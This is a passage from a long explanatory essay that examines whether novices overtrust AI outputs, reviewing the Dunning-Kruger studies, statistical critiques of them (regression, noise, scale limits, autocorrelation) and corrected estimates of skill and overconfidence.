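# Whether novices are overconfident in AI outputs or only appear to be

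## What it means to say that novices trust AI too much

Many researchers and journalists believe that inexperienced people trust artificial intelligence (AI) too much and that experts do not. The belief concerns people deciding whether to act on an answer or recommendation from an AI system, such as a chatbot or a program that reads X-rays. Writers often connect it with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who score lowest on a test overestimate their results the most. Critics of that finding argue that much of it is a statistical artifact, a pattern that comes from how researchers measure or group their data rather than from people's psychology.

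When researchers say that novices trust AI too much, they are usually summarizing earlier work. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, write that experts discount even superior recommendations, while novices follow "even low-quality advice without sufficient scrutiny". *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), on people who answer questions together with an AI, makes a milder claim, that experts in a subject sometimes show a justified skepticism that novices lack. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that the novices more often copied and pasted, handed whole tasks to the AI and skimmed its output. The experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically. But the careful habits that preserved people's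 understanding also tended to leave more of the task undone.

Journalists make a similar claim about programmers. The Decoder, reporting on a 2025 survey of nearly 50,000 developers by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, wrote that the divide over trust grows with experience, with 20% of veteran developers "highly" distrusting AI tools and only 3% strongly trusting them. But about 3% of all respondents also reported high trust, so the veterans stood out for their distrust, and the figures do not show that beginners were especially trusting. Other press reports refer to the Dunning-Kruger effect by name. Landymore (2025), in *AI Is Causing a Grim New Twist on the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, applied it to everyone who uses AI tools, "no matter how smart". Live Science's *The more that people use AI* reported that using AI nearly removes the effect. In the study it described, people of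 every skill level tended to overestimate the quality of the answers they got with a chatbot's help, and the most experienced AI users did so the most, which is close to the opposite of the usual claim about novices.

Part of the confusion is that the belief about novices combines two claims, that unskilled people overrate their own ability and that inexperienced people overrate AI. Evidence for the first does not automatically support the second, and can even count against it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision to rely on an AI as depending on how likely users think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. If the AI's perceived accuracy and the stakes stay the same, people who overrate themselves have less reason to follow the AI. By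 that logic, the overconfident low scorers of the Dunning-Kruger effect should be the people who ignore good advice.

Inferring from the Dunning-Kruger effect that novices trust AI too much requires assuming that people who cannot tell good answers from bad in their own work cannot do so in an AI's work either. This assumption is plausible but not sufficient, because someone who judges answers badly might reject right ones as often as they accept wrong ones.

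In a survey of 105 software developers by Kudriavtseva et al., novices tended to say that generative AI made them better at writing secure code, while advanced developers tended to say that it made them worse. The more experienced developers also trusted the security of AI-written code less. The first result is about self-assessments and the second is about beliefs about a tool, but both are based on perceptions. The novices may have been right, since a tool can easily help a beginner and get in the way of an expert.

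Whether novices overestimate AI's accuracy matters for training and warnings, because teaching people how often AI errs corrects only those who underestimate its error rate. If novices do not underestimate it, warnings aimed at them may lead them to reject good advice, while experts who do need a warning go without one.

### The 1999 studies

The Dunning-Kruger effect is named after two psychologists who gave four tests to Cornell undergraduates and reported the results in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999). In the humor test, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and were scored on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Another 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a preparation guide for the law school entrance exam, and 84 took a 20-question grammar test. A final group of 140 attempted ten card puzzles. Each puzzle showed four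 cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". The student had to pick which cards to turn over to test the rule (here A and 4).

The students also estimated their percentile within the group, where 0 meant the bottom, 50 exactly average and 99 the top. In the logic, grammar and card tests, they also guessed how many questions they had answered correctly. Kruger and Dunning then sorted the students into quarters by score and drew a graph with two lines. One line shows each quarter's actual average percentile. It has to climb steeply, because sorting by score puts the bottom quarter near the 12th percentile and the top quarter near the 88th. The other line shows the average percentile that each quarter guessed, and it is much flatter. It is far above the first line for the bottom quarter and below it for the top quarter.

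The table gives the averages for the bottom and top quarters in the three tests where students guessed both their rank on the test and their score.

| Test | Quarter | Actual percentile | Guessed percentile | Actual score | Guessed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (20 questions) | Bottom | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Logic (20 questions) | Top | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (20 questions) | Bottom | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
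| Grammar (20 questions) | Top | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card puzzles (10) | Bottom | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| Card puzzles (10) | Top | 90 | 79 | 10 | just under 9 |

In the humor test, students rated only their ability to recognize what is funny. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th.

People often misread the effect as meaning that the ignorant are more sure of themselves than the knowledgeable. Kruger and Dunning encouraged this reading by quoting Darwin's remark that "ignorance more frequently begets confidence than does knowledge", but in each of their tests in the table, the bottom quarter guessed a lower rank for themselves than the top quarter did. Even in the logic test, which Fortune (2023) retold for general readers, the lowest scorers guessed 62 and the highest 68. The only exception is the guessed score in that same test,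 which was 14.2 for the bottom quarter and 14.0 for the top, and those groups had just 11 and 13 students. The low scorers did see themselves as weaker than the best students, but they badly underestimated how much weaker they were.

The paper's "incompetent" students were undergraduates at a selective university, and they were incompetent only in the sense that they had done worse than their classmates on one test. Kruger and Dunning add that the effect should vanish when a person has no idea how to begin a task. Most people know, for example, that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. This limit matters for AI because people often ask a chatbot about things they know they cannot do.

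Kruger and Dunning explained their results by arguing that people need the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to notice an ungrammatical one, so those who lack it make mistakes and also fail to see them. In one of two tests of this explanation, they called back the bottom and top quarters some weeks after the grammar test and had each student grade five classmates' papers. The top quarter's grades correlated with the papers' true scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom quarter's at only 0.37. This is the part of the 1999 paper closest to the claim about AI, since the students were judging answers that someone else had produced. However, Kruger and Dunning reported the size of the grading errors but not their direction, so the result does not show that weak students were too generous.

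For the other test, they gave half of the card-puzzle group a short training packet on solving such puzzles, then asked all 140 students to mark their own answers right or wrong. Low scorers who had read the packet correctly judged 9.3 of their ten answers, against 3.5 for low scorers who had not. The trained low scorers also lowered their average estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0. This is good evidence that learning to solve a problem lets people see their earlier mistakes. But all ten puzzles depend on the same principle, so the packet came close to giving students the answers.

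Kruger and Dunning anticipated the main objection. Guesses and scores correlate only loosely, and people who are extreme on one of two loosely related measures tend to be less extreme on the other. This effect, called regression toward the mean, makes some overestimation among the lowest scorers nearly certain. Kruger and Dunning replied that regression alone would produce errors of similar size at both ends, but the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's. Much of the later dispute is about whether that reply works.

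### Three ways to be overconfident

Suppose a student gets 12 of 20 questions right, which puts her in the middle of her class. If she guesses she got 15, she overestimates her score. If she says she beat 70% of the class, she overrates her rank. If she says she is 90% sure of each answer, she is too certain, because only 60% of her answers are right. She can make any one of these errors without the others.

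The 1999 logic test shows that people can estimate their score accurately and still overestimate their rank. The 45 students guessed on average that they had answered 13.3 questions correctly, and the true average was 12.9, a difference well within chance. But they put their performance on average at the 61st percentile, where the true average must be about 50. Psychologists call this tendency to rate oneself above the average person the better-than-average effect. Estimating one's rank also requires estimating how other people did, and the best students got this wrong too. The top quarter on the grammar test guessed their score almost exactly but put their rank 19 percentile points too low. After grading their classmates' papers, they raised their estimates of their rank but did not change their estimates of their score.

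Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, give an example of excessive certainty. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked hard questions, chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and let people decline to answer. People with access to the AI were right about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. This result is for participants in general, not novices in particular, and only for questions selected to make the AI fail.

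Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Someone who is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60% of them right has perfect calibration but no metacognitive sensitivity, because their confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check.

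### Which novices, and too much of what

Studies of AI users apply the word "novice" to at least three groups. A task novice has little skill or training in the task, like a first-year radiology trainee. An AI novice has little knowledge or experience of AI systems, whatever their skill in the task, like a senior radiologist who has never used an AI tool. A low performer has a low score in the study at hand, which may reflect low skill or bad luck. The students who scored in the bottom quarter in the 1999 studies were low performers, and their results don't show how AI novices behave.

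Wolczynski and colleagues define experts as people who rate their own financial expertise highly, whether or not they have credentials. This definition makes sense for studying who feels able to overrule advice, but if Kruger and Dunning are right, it also counts some of the weakest performers as experts.

The studies differ as much in what they measure as in whom they measure. Self-assessment is what people think of their own ability or work. Belief about the AI is how often they expect it to be right, and overtrust is expecting it to be right more often than it is. Reliance is acting on its advice, whether or not the advice is right. For example, a man asks a chatbot which paint will stick to his bathroom tiles. He admits that he knows nothing about paint, so he does not overrate himself. If he expects the chatbot to get such questions wrong one time in five, and it does, he does not overtrust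 it either. He buys the paint it names anyway, because the wrong tin would waste only an afternoon and the nearest paint shop where he could ask is across town. A researcher who saw only the purchase might well count him as a trusting novice.

Some users rely on AI without fully trusting it. A student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) knew that AI makes mistakes, but she turned to it because nobody would judge her question, and said, "I use it way more than I probably should." Students in that study trusted human teaching staff more than AI but often avoided asking them out of embarrassment. Ibrahim and colleagues separate trust, a state of mind, from reliance, an action, and note that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload.

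The field's terms often blur the differences between believing an AI's answers, acting on them, and being willing to use AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) uses "overtrust" to mean dropping a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Participants without prior AI experience did this in 40.2% of the cases where their first answer was correct and the AI's was wrong, compared with 32.3% for participants with experience. A clearer term is wrong-advice acceptance, the share of an AI's wrong answers that a person adopts. The Next Web's *Knowing less about AI makes people more open to having it* (2025) reports that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, but this does not show how far they believe its answers.

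"Overreliance" has the same problem. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives a common definition of it as accepting incorrect AI predictions. This is easy to measure, but it means that anyone who follows an AI is overrelying whenever the AI is wrong. A stricter definition is following an AI more than would give the best expected result, given what the person knows. The choice of definition can determine what a study appears to find. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had never tutored, on decisions about tutoring, with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. The non-tutors followed the AI more and accepted more of its wrong suggestions, so they overrelied more by the common definition, but they also made more correct decisions overall.

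## How test noise and general optimism produce the Dunning-Kruger graph

Random numbers can reproduce most of the 1999 graph. Gaze (2023), in *Debunking the Dunning–Kruger effect*, describes how he and his colleagues gave 1,154 imaginary people random test scores and unrelated random self-ratings from 1 to 100. They then sorted them into quarters by score, as Kruger and Dunning had done. The bottom quarter's average score was at the 12.5th percentile, as it must be in any group. But because the self-ratings were unrelated to the scores, the average self-rating in every quarter was about 50. The bottom quarter therefore seems to overrate itself by about 37.5 points, and the top quarter, at the 87.5th percentile, seems to underrate itself by the same amount.

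The number 1,154 comes from *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements* (Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues, 2016), which compared the science literacy scores and self-ratings of 1,154 real people with a random imitation of them. The real self-ratings were not random, and a second paper on the same people, *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues, 2017), rejects the idea that self-assessment is mostly noise. Real people have some idea of their rank, so the invented people show only what the graph would look like if nobody did.

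Ackerman, Beier and Bowen (2002), whom Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* quotes, simulated 500 pairs of numbers, one for knowledge and one for self-reported knowledge, with a weak correlation of 0.19 between them. The bottom quarter averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge but only 0.21 below it in self-report. The top quarter averaged 1.36 above the mean in knowledge but only 0.27 above it in self-report. The bottom quarter seemed overconfident and the top quarter too modest, although the same rule had generated everyone's self-report.

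In both simulations, the errors are about equal for the lowest and highest scorers. In the 1999 tests of logic, grammar and card puzzles, the bottom quarter misjudged its rank by roughly three times as much as the top quarter did. Kruger and Dunning were right that regression toward the mean alone could not explain this difference. But most people also rate themselves above average, and adding that tendency to the simulation produces the larger error at the bottom.

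### Adding optimism

A short formula combines the two ingredients:

expected self-rating = 50 + b + r(P − 50)

Here P is a person's actual percentile, r is the correlation between actual percentile and self-rating, and b is general optimism, the number of points by which the average person overrates their rank. If r were 1 and b were 0, people would on average place themselves correctly. If r were 0, self-ratings would carry no information about rank.

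Suppose r is 0.3 and b is 15. The bottom quarter's average percentile is 12.5, which is 37.5 points below the middle. Multiplying that gap by 0.3 shrinks it to about 11 points. The expected self-rating is then 50 + 15 − 11, or about 54, so the bottom quarter overrates itself by about 41 points. The top quarter's expected self-rating is 50 + 15 + 11, or about 76, which is about 11 points too low. The table lists the results for these and other values, rounded to whole points.

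| r | b | Bottom quarter's self-rating | Error | Top quarter's self-rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | +38 | 50 | −38 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 39 | +26 | 61 | −26 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 54 | +41 | 76 | −11 |
| 0 | 15 | 65 | +53 | 65 | −23 |
| 0.3 | −15 | 24 | +11 | 46 | −41 |

The third row is close to the 1999 card puzzles, where the bottom quarter guessed the 53rd percentile and the top quarter the 79th. The fourth row resembles the logic test, where they guessed the 62nd and 68th. A straight line through the bottom and top quarters of the 1999 data gives a b of 15 or 16 on all three tests, with a slope of 0.08 for logic, 0.11 for grammar and 0.34 for the card puzzles. This agreement shows that an asymmetry as large as the one in 1999 can arise when weak and strong performers are equally optimistic and know equally little about their rank. It does not confirm the formula, because a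 line can be drawn through any two points.

If general optimism causes the asymmetry, the asymmetry should shrink wherever people are not optimistic on average. The logic test offers a rough check, because the students' average guess at their score was almost exactly right. The bottom quarter overestimated their scores by 4.6 questions, and the top quarter underestimated theirs by 2.9. Those errors are much closer in size than the errors the two groups made in guessing their rank, which were 50 and 18 percentile points. In the grammar test, where even the top quarter guessed slightly too high, the asymmetry in scores remained.

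### Why the line is flat

For simplicity, the formula uses the correlation, r, as the slope of the line. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) points out that people often confuse the two. The slope equals r multiplied by the spread of the self-ratings and divided by the spread of the actual results. If self-ratings are half as spread out as results, a correlation of 0.3 gives a slope of 0.15. If they are more spread out than results, the slope can be 1 even when the correlation is low.

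Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, simulated 1,000 people whose skill had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and gave them a test that measured skill perfectly. Each person's self-rating was their true skill plus a random error with a standard deviation of 30. These people knew very little about their own skill, and the correlation between skill and self-rating works out at about 0.45. Yet there was no Dunning-Kruger effect, because at every skill level the people who guessed too high balanced those who guessed too low.

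This result shows that imperfect knowledge of how they did makes the line flatter only if people's guesses are not too widely scattered. In practice, people with little to go on tend to keep their guesses near the middle. But the critique in Replication Index overstates the case by calling the effect a statistical necessity whenever people are not perfectly aware of how they did.

People with little evidence about their own skill have good reason to guess that they are near average. In Greenberg and Cobeta's example, someone who has never played darts should guess that she is about average among beginners. After three misses she should lower that guess a little, since decent players miss too, and after a hundred terrible throws she should conclude that she is bad at darts. Until they have that much evidence, weak players who reason well will tend to rate themselves too high, and strong players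 too low. Greenberg and Cobeta consider this a real effect, not an artifact, but it involves no irrationality or deficit specific to unskilled people.

Greenberg and Cobeta compared this account with data from 1,817 Americans who took a set of intelligence tasks and estimated how many of 100 random people they would beat. The bottom quarter put itself at the 63rd percentile on average and the top quarter at the 70th. A simulation in which people guessed too close to the average gave a line with the right slope, but it lay too low. Adding 6 IQ points to every simulated self-rating moved the line almost exactly onto the real one. Those 6 points put the average self-rating at the 65th percentile, which matches the b of 15 in the formula. Since Greenberg and Cobeta chose the numbers to fit the data, the match shows only that these two causes are enough to produce the line, and other causes could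 produce it too.

### When the test is wrong about the person

The explanation so far assumes that the test is accurate and that people judge their own skill poorly. An unreliable test can produce a similar graph even if everyone knows their own skill perfectly. Critics and defenders of the effect have often treated these two causes as one.

Suppose that a test score is the sum of true skill and luck, and that luck has nothing to do with skill. Suppose also that everyone knows their true skill and adds the same amount of optimism, b, when rating it. Then:

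score = skill + luck

self-rating = skill + b

overestimation = self-rating − score = b − luck

Skill drops out of the last line, leaving only optimism and luck. People with low scores have had more bad luck than average, so they appear to overestimate themselves the most. The size of this effect depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. The rest, 1 − reliability, comes from luck. The slope of overestimation on score is therefore −(1 − reliability).

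At a reliability of 0.7, the slope is −0.3. When a student scores 20 points below the class average, on average 14 of those points reflect lower skill and 6 reflect bad luck. If she correctly rates her skill as 14 points below average, the researcher will record her as 6 points overconfident, plus any optimism she shares with everyone else. By the same reasoning, a student who scores 20 points above average will look 6 points underconfident. The science literacy test that Nuhfer and colleagues used had a reliability of 0.84, so luck alone would produce a slope of −0.16.

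Whether the student made a mistake depends on what the researcher asked. If the question was how good she is at logic, she was right and her test score was too low. If the question was how many answers she got right, she guessed too high because she did not know she had been unlucky. Replication Index notes that someone who answers 60% of a test correctly has a true score of 60% on that test, however poorly the test measures ability. But overestimating her score because of bad luck does not show that she lacks insight into her skill.

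Luck on the test can explain only part of the nearly flat line from the 1999 logic test, which has a slope of 0.08. For luck alone to produce that slope, the test's reliability would have to be about 0.08, meaning that differences in scores would be almost entirely luck. Most of the flatness must therefore come from self-ratings that track performance poorly. Sorting people by their scores on a second test removes the error caused by luck on the first, but as *Skill and self-knowledge* points out, it does not remove the effects of noise in the self-ratings.

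Any study that sorts people by their results in the study itself has the same problem, including studies of chatbot users. Some of the low performers will have had a bad day, and that alone will make the group's self-ratings look inflated.

### The ends of the scale

A student at the 5th percentile can underrate herself by at most 5 points but overrate herself by up to 95. Students near the top of the scale have more room to underrate themselves. If students near either end make random errors, the limits of the scale push their average guess toward the middle.

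Magnus and Peresetsky argue that these limits explain the whole effect. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow, who had just finished the first of two equal parts of a statistics exam, to predict their grade on the whole exam from 0 to 100. Students earned a bonus point if their prediction was within 3 points of their grade. They were not optimistic on average, as their mean prediction was 38.6 and their mean grade was 39.8.

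In the first version of their model, each prediction is the student's actual grade plus a random error, and any prediction below 0 or above 100 is set to 0 or 100. The error had an estimated standard deviation of 12.5 points, so these limits matter only for grades near 0 or 100. The lower limit raises the average prediction by about 0.3 points for a student with a grade of 20 and by about 1.5 points for a student with a grade of 10.

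Since no student predicts 0 or 100, Magnus and Peresetsky then changed the model so that a guess below 0 becomes some low positive number and a guess above 100 becomes some number below 100. This version produces a more curved line that comes close to the data for weak students but fits strong students less well. To match the whole curve in the data, they fitted the model to the average predictions alone, which required a random error with a standard deviation of 29.6. The actual gaps between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of only 13.

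Magnus and Peresetsky conclude that the effect is a statistical artifact that needs no psychological explanation, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Limits on the scale do bend the line at its ends, and they matter more for percentiles, where a quarter of people always lie within 25 points of each end. But the close fit depends on much larger errors than the students made, so something besides the limits was probably pulling the students' predictions toward the middle.

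A test so hard that many people get the lowest possible score cannot distinguish bad performers from terrible ones. Greenberg and Cobeta found in simulations that raising the lowest possible score and lowering the highest one produced a small Dunning-Kruger effect, which grew when they also made the test noisier.

### Hard tasks reverse the pattern

General optimism varies by task. In a separate 1999 paper, Kruger found that people rate themselves above average at easy things and below average at hard ones. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated that study with a preregistered plan and got the same result. This may be partly because people know more about themselves than about others, so someone struggling with a hard test can easily forget that everyone else is struggling too.

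In the formula, a hard task makes b negative. When b is −15, as in the last row of the table, the bottom quarter overrates itself by only 11 points, while the top quarter underrates itself by 41. The top quarter judges itself less accurately than the bottom quarter, although nobody's insight has changed. When b is 0, both quarters are wrong by the same amount.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) compared the best and worst performers on 12 tasks in three studies. On moderately difficult tasks, the two groups judged their own rank about equally well. On harder tasks, the best performers were less accurate than the worst. Burson and colleagues concluded that people at all skill levels make similar errors, and that random noise plus a shared bias is enough to explain who looks accurate.

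When a task gets harder, the worst performers become the better judges of their rank. This is a serious problem for the claim that low skill itself makes people misjudge their rank, because the claim doesn't explain it. A defender could reply, probably correctly, that the worst performers on a hard task are accurate only by accident, because everyone guesses low and they happen to be low. But the same reasoning applies to the top performers on an easy task, who look perceptive because everyone guesses high and they happen to be high.

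Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, report that people overestimate their scores on difficult tasks but believe they did worse than others, and underestimate their scores on easy tasks but believe they did better than others. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) uses the overestimation on difficult tasks to explain the Dunning-Kruger effect. Weak students find more tests hard than strong students do, so if people generally overestimate their scores on tests they find hard, weak students will do so more often.

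### The 2002 exchange

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller first made the statistical criticism in detail in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). (Krueger is not the Kruger of Kruger and Dunning. Daily Nous' *Dunning-Kruger Discussion* (2022) corrected an item that credited the criticism to Kruger.) They repeated the 1999 procedure, got the same lopsided errors, and argued that regression and the better-than-average effect together were enough to explain them. When they statistically removed either effect, the errors were no longer lopsided. The formula gives the same result, since with no optimism both ends are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, and with perfect self-knowledge everyone is wrong by b.

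Krueger and Mueller also tested Kruger and Dunning's explanation. If weak students overrate themselves because they cannot tell good answers from bad, a measure of that ability should account for the link between low scores and overestimation. Krueger and Mueller tried several such measures, and none did. This result counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because a poor measure of the ability would fail in the same way. They also found that high performers were more likely to make the mistake of ignoring their own estimates of how others had done when they estimated their rank.

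Krueger and Mueller argued that self-ratings correlate imperfectly with scores. They also argued, without clearly separating the two points, that the tests were unreliable, so the worst performers were "not as deficient as they seem". Kruger and Dunning's reply in the same issue dealt mainly with the second argument. They agreed that unreliability could contribute to the pattern but held that it could not fully explain it.

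They were right on that point, as the near-zero slope of the logic test suggests, but their reply did not answer the first argument. Replication Index argues that this misunderstanding shaped the next two decades of research, because psychologists came to believe that correcting for an unreliable test fully accounted for regression. Dunning still described the regression argument that way in 2015.

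He did answer the first argument elsewhere, writing in 2011 that calling the pattern a regression effect is "merely relabeling it", since one still has to explain why people's ratings follow their performance so loosely. This is a fair demand, because regression describes how two imperfectly related measures behave but doesn't explain why they are imperfectly related. However, there are ordinary explanations, such as a lack of feedback, cautious guessing and ignorance of how others did, and they apply to strong performers as well as weak ones.

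*Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* (Greitemeyer, 2020) reports the same pattern in people's ratings of their own looks, a trait that requires no skill. A person does not need to be attractive to recognize attractiveness, so Kruger and Dunning's explanation does not obviously apply, but noise and optimism still do.

Kruger and Dunning's best evidence is in the parts of their 1999 paper that do not depend on the graph. Students who read the training packet lowered their estimates of their own scores, which regression to the mean does not explain. What produced the graph is a separate question from whether such experiments show that weak performers in general fail to notice their mistakes.

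The dispute restarted in 2022 in much the same form. In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala accused researchers of "double dipping" by using one test score both to rank people by ability and to decide whether their self-ratings are too high. Dunning replied in The Psychologist, the society's magazine, that McIntosh and Della Sala had discussed only a small part of the research and had cited Krueger and Mueller's complaint but ignored work that contradicted it.

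### The autocorrelation argument

A more sweeping version of the criticism spread online in 2022, when the blogger Blair Fix argued in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (Economics from the Top Down) that the effect has nothing to do with psychology. If x is the test score and y is the self-rating, readers of the graph are looking at how the gap between the two lines, y − x, changes as x rises. Because x is on both sides of that comparison, the gap will tend to fall as x rises even if x and y are unrelated. Fix demonstrated this with 1,000 pairs of random numbers.

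Fix's arithmetic is correct. If x and y are unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between y − x and x is about −0.71. He calls this "autocorrelation", a term statisticians normally use for a series of measurements that correlates with its own earlier values. His mistake is to describe the random numbers as data without a Dunning-Kruger effect. They represent people whose self-ratings have no connection to their performance. Data without the effect would come from people who know how well they did, so y would equal x, the gap would always be 0, and putting x on both sides would create no pattern. Several readers objected along these lines, both under Fix's post and at Daily Nous, where one commenter added that such a lack of connection would itself be an interesting discovery.

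A broken bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms produces a similar pattern. It overstates the weight of light people and understates the weight of heavy people, so its error has a perfect negative correlation with real weight. These errors are real rather than an artifact, and they are largest for the people furthest from 70 kilograms. But they don't show that the scale has a special problem with light people, because it shows the same number whatever a person weighs.

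The way researchers sort people can create that false impression. *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, a post on a statistics blog, recommends plotting actual results against predictions, not the other way around. Suppose self-ratings and results are equally spread out, with a correlation of 0.3 and no general optimism. If a researcher sorts people by self-rating, the most confident quarter will rate itself at about the 88th percentile but average about the 61st, while the least confident quarter will rate itself at about the 13th but average about the 39th. The researcher could then report that confident people overrate themselves and modest people underrate themselves. This would be as true of these people as the Dunning-Kruger finding, but neither would show that one group has less insight than the other.

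Dunning, quoted in Daily Nous, responds to the charge of artifact by saying that the misjudgment remains "regardless of what may be producing it", so the effect is real and only its cause is in dispute. He is right about errors that come from poor self-knowledge. A student at the 12th percentile who believes she is at the 62nd may skip studying she needs, whether she can't see her errors or made a sensible guess from too little evidence. But his argument fails for errors that come from an unreliable test, because the student may have judged her skill correctly while the researcher misjudged it.

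Accepting this reply also means giving up the claim that made the effect famous, that incompetence keeps people from seeing how badly they perform. Supporting that claim requires evidence that weak performers' self-ratings are less informative about their performance than stronger performers' self-ratings are about theirs. The graph cannot show this because its two lines only connect the averages of four groups.

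## What is left after correcting for noisy test scores

Researchers have tried several ways to correct the Dunning-Kruger graph for luck in test scores. In most of these studies, less skilled people still overrate themselves more than skilled people do, although the gap is smaller than the raw scores suggest. But a well-known 2020 study found no sign of the effect, and a 2026 paper reports that the most skilled people were the most overconfident.

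Researchers disagree partly because they define the Dunning-Kruger effect differently. Let k be the number of points by which self-ratings rise, on average, for each extra point of true skill. If k is 1, weak and strong performers overrate themselves equally. If k is below 1, weak performers overrate themselves more. Some researchers count any k below 1 as a Dunning-Kruger effect. Others require a lower k among weak performers than among strong ones, because Kruger and Dunning's explanation implies that weak performers know less about their own skill. If k were 0.4 for everybody, a study could report a large effect under the first definition and none under the second.

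### Adding a second test

Bad luck on a test can make people look overconfident. To correct for this, researchers can give two tests, sort people by their scores on one, and calculate overestimation from the other. Krueger and Mueller did this in 2002 and found no Dunning-Kruger effect.

Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, point out that sorting people by a second test causes an error of its own. The second test is noisy too, so the people who score lowest on it are not as unskilled as they look, and any real link between skill and overconfidence seems weaker than it is. Krueger and Mueller's two difficult tests correlated at only 0.17, and their two easy tests at 0.56. If the tests in each pair were equally reliable, sorting by the second one would shrink a real link to about 17% of its true size for the difficult tests and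 56% for the easy ones. Krueger and Mueller's failure to find a link is therefore weak evidence that none existed.

Feld and colleagues instead use the second test as an instrumental variable, a tool that economists often use when they cannot measure something accurately. The calculation is:

change in overconfidence per point of skill = covariance of overestimation and second score ÷ covariance of first score and second score

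Covariance measures how much two things vary together. Dividing by the second covariance corrects for the noise in the second test, and the result equals k − 1.

Suppose both tests have a reliability of 0.7, and each point of skill below average adds half a point of overconfidence. Students who scored 20 points below average on the second test are typically only 14 points below average in skill, and the other 6 points are bad luck. Their luck on the first test was average, so they scored 14 points below average on it, and they overestimated themselves by 7 points more than the average student did. Dividing 7 by 14 gives the correct answer, 0.5, whereas dividing 7 by 20 gives only 0.35.

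The table compares this method with three others, using the same reliability of 0.7. Each number is the estimated change in overconfidence for one extra point of skill.

| Method | Estimate if the truth is 0 | Estimate if the truth is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One test for both purposes | −0.30 | −0.65 |
| One test, result divided by its reliability | −0.43 | −0.93 |
| Sorting by a second test | 0 | −0.35 |
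| Second test as an instrument | 0 | −0.50 |

In 2008, Ehrlinger and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, used the method in the second row to answer Krueger and Mueller. Feld and colleagues note that this method increases the error, because luck has already made the estimate too large and the division enlarges it further. Dunning nevertheless cited the 2008 work in The Psychologist as evidence that the effect remains once researchers remove the noise.

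The instrument works only if luck on the second test is unrelated to skill, to overconfidence and to luck on the first test. A student who was ill for both tests would break the last condition. A student who became more confident because of a lucky result on the second test would break the condition about overconfidence.

### Predicting an exam grade

Feld and colleagues applied the method to economics students at Maastricht University. Four weeks before an exam, the students predicted their grades on a scale from 0 to 10. Those whose predictions came within a quarter of a point entered a draw for two €20 vouchers. The instrument was each student's average first-year grade, usually based on eight courses, all graded at least eight months before the exam. The 67 students with complete data predicted 7.07 on average and got 6.45.

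With the exam alone, overestimation fell by 0.77 points for every extra grade point. With the instrument it fell by 0.60, so luck accounted for a little over a fifth of the original figure. The corrected k is 0.40. By the coefficients in the paper, a student at the 10th percentile of skill would predict about 1.8 points too much, and a student at the 90th about 0.2 too little. (The paper prints 1.41 for the weaker student, which does not follow from its own coefficients.)

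The limits of the scale, which Magnus and Peresetsky blame for the whole effect, can explain little of this, because only one student got the lowest possible grade and none got the highest. But the pass mark of 5.5 seems to have acted as another limit, since no student predicted a lower grade, although at least a quarter of them got 5.1 or lower. Students who expected to fail may have dropped out before filling in the questionnaire, or they may have been unwilling to write down a failing grade. Either would lower k even if the students didn't lack insight.

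Feld and colleagues treat 0.60 as a minimum because their instrument could hide part of the effect if lucky first-year grades made some students more confident. The instrument also captures only the skill that shows up in both the exam and the earlier courses, so it counts a special talent for this one subject as luck.

The correction removes luck from the exam grades but doesn't change the predictions, which were much less spread out than the grades (a standard deviation of 0.86 against 2.01). Students who had little idea how the exam would go, and sensibly guessed near a typical grade, would produce the same result. So the study is good evidence that weak students overrated their skill by more than strong students did, but it does not show that the weak students were worse at judging themselves.

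*Skill and self-knowledge* measured skill on a separate block of trials, and the less skilled still overestimated themselves more. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.43 when people estimated their score and −0.57 when they estimated how they compared with others.

### Looking for uneven errors

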